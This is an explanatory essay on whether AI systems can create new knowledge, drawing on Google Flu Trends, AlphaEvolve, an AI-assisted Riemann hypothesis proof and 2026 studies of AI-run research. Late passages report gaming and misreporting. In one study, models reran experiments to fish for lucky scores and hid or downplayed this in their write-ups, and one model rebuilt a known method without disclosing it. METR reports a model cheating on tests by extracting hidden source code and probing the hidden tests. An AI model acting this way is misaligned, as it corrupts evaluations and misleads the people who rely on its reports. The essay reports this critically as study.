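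Training has also changed. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe models that write out intermediate steps, test them and correct mistakes. Developers train these models partly by rewarding answers that a program can verify. The argument about 1633 depends on a model's answers reflecting how often people have said something, but this kind of training rewards a correct answer even if hardly anyone has given it. Kempt and Lavie still expect such reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

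Some real-world evidence supports Felin's worry. In the debate, he describes a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capital firms that adopted machine learning to choose investments. These firms backed more companies that resembled past successes and fewer of the unusual ones that became rare, very large successes. Jessica Hullman, who takes a middle position in the same debate, thinks language models can speed up many steps of strategic planning, but that people still have to check the results, especially when past data are a poor guide.

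### A flu forecast from a single number

People also predict well without any theory. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Official figures were delayed, and Google hoped searches would reveal an outbreak sooner. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with past flu figures and kept the 45 that together matched those figures best.

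Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came in spring and summer, when the searches it used were a poor guide to flu levels. After Google revised it, the system overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's flu estimates with a simple rule that predicts the latest observed value. From 2007 to 2015, Google's estimates were off by 0.38 percentage points on average, and the rule's predictions by 0.20. If flu accounts for 2.0% of visits one week and 2.3% the next, the rule is wrong by 0.3 points, but its next prediction is 2.3%. Google's system had no such correction. If a frightening news story made healthy people search for flu symptoms, its estimate could stay too high for weeks.

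A human heuristic beat large-scale extrapolation, though neither method used a causal model of how flu spreads. The search data were still useful when combined with official figures. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, David Lazer and colleagues (2014) tested a later period and found an average error of 0.486 for Google's estimates, 0.311 for a forecast from delayed official figures, and 0.232 for the two combined. But a health minister couldn't use any of these forecasts to work out how many cases closing the schools would prevent.

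### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs by building on earlier attempts. Alexander Novikov and colleagues described it in 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that runs and scores any version. In each round, AlphaEvolve shows a language model some earlier programs and their scores. The model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the new program, and a database keeps promising programs as starting points for later rounds.

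The database is designed to keep some programs that aren't the best overall. Suppose a company runs jobs on machines with 10 units of memory each and wants to use as few machines as possible. Jobs arrive one at a time and can't be moved once assigned. On Monday the jobs need 4, 5, 6 and 5 units, in that order, and on Tuesday 3, 3 and 4. Each rule below opens a new machine when no open one qualifies.

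| Rule for using an open machine | Machines on Monday | Machines on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job fits | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The job fills it exactly | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The job fills it exactly or leaves at least 2 units | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The search starts with the first rule. The language model proposes the second, which does worse in total but better on Monday, so the database keeps both. Given both rules, the model proposes a third that combines their strengths. A search that kept only the rule with the lowest total would have discarded the second rule before the model could use it.

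AlphaEvolve ran a similar search for Google's data centres, where a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors. The search produced a heuristic, a short formula for choosing which machine should run a job. DeepMind scored candidate formulas in a simulator that replayed past jobs, then checked the best one on more recent jobs. Google adopted it, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

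AlphaEvolve also found a new result in mathematics, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice reduces the number for 4-by-4 tables to 49.

The language model that proposes changes may be extending patterns in human-written code, but the evaluator tests what each change does, so every score is in effect the result of an intervention on the program. For the data centres, people also supplied a causal model, since the simulator computes how past jobs would have run under a rule that nobody used at the time. The simulator assumes that a new rule wouldn't change which jobs people submit. Google's measurements after adopting the rule agreed with the simulator's results.

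AlphaEvolve as a whole plausibly meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it would have produced different programs if changes to the code had affected the scores differently. The finished scheduling rule doesn't meet it, because the rule no longer adapts.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It is about a function that begins as the sum

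ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The hypothesis says that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. Computers had confirmed this for more than ten trillion zeros.

No number of confirmed cases is enough by itself to prove that a pattern holds for all numbers. A standard formula for estimating how many primes are below a given number gives a slightly high answer for every large number anyone has checked. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low, so extrapolating from the checked cases would lead to the wrong conclusion. The first exception is probably near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

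On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

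Felin and Holweg had written that a language model is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems". The proof refutes this as a general claim. They said they were describing existing systems and that later ones might do better, but Felin repeated the main argument in March 2026. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, published in the same journal, McBride (2026) attributed language models' inability to make new scientific breakthroughs to limits in their architecture. A defender could reply that Claude only recombined existing mathematical techniques. If so, recombination is enough to settle a problem that had been open for 167 years. Lakhani made a similar point about the Wright brothers.

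The proof doesn't show that Claude could have developed the Wrights' aeroplane. A computer can check a proof without any experiment on the world, whereas a medical treatment can look plausible at every step and still make patients worse. A failed attempt at a proof also uses only computing time. Nobody can intervene on a prime number, so the proof required no knowledge of what interventions do.

### Research that needs experiments

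AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. A new training method has to work in practice, but the experiments run on computers, so an AI system can carry them out by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers then compared the results with a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had access to the internet.

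GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown and excluding gains from luck, the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. When their ideas didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If a change has no effect and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. The models' notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats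 out of its write-up.

The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all by partly rebuilding it, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. Coming up with a good method was therefore only part of the difficulty, since a model can still fail to make a known method work. All four models could run their own experiments, so a lack of access to interventions doesn't explain the failures.

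Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a less clearly defined kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both.

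The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. According to its essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers, and stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

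Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The essay acknowledges that its writers are known for a particular position on how far AI can automate research. A reader commented that planning and budgeting depend on both the model and the software around it, which is plausible given how much the setup changed scores on ARC-AGI-3.

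AI systems do better on problems where a number measures success. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system called TTT-Discover, which wrote a low-level program for graphics chips that improved on the best human version by more than 15%. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones, "but executed better". The same post credits people with a deeper advance, a training method called Muon that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%.

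The gap may be closing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can complete tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the people tested, and the models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

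### What a good record leaves out

Hong's result differs from the others partly because of who chose the tasks. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems where a program can score the answer. Companies may choose tasks for AI in a similar way. The introduction to a special issue on strategy, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that firms will use AI first where they can best measure its performance, even if other tasks need deeper reasoning. Failures also tend to go unreported. The report by Novikov and colleagues is more informative than most because it gives results for all of the more than 50 mathematical problems they tried. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

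People contribute to many of the successes too. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early work on the proof, and engineers wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators. To measure the machine's share, researchers need a comparison. Lakhani describes an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did 40% better than others on tasks within the model's abilities and 20% worse on tasks beyond them. The experiment measures how the model affected the consultants' work, but not what it could have done alone.

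A high score also doesn't necessarily show how a system got it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The model's overall result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. Similarly, a hospital program could raise its recorded recovery rate by marking sick patients as recovered.

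Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without its database of earlier attempts, so the language model had to start from the same original program every time. AlphaEvolve did worse on both kinds of mathematical problem they tried, one of which was finding ways to multiply matrices. The experiment shows that learning from earlier scores contributed to AlphaEvolve's success, but not whether the language model understood why one program scored higher than another.
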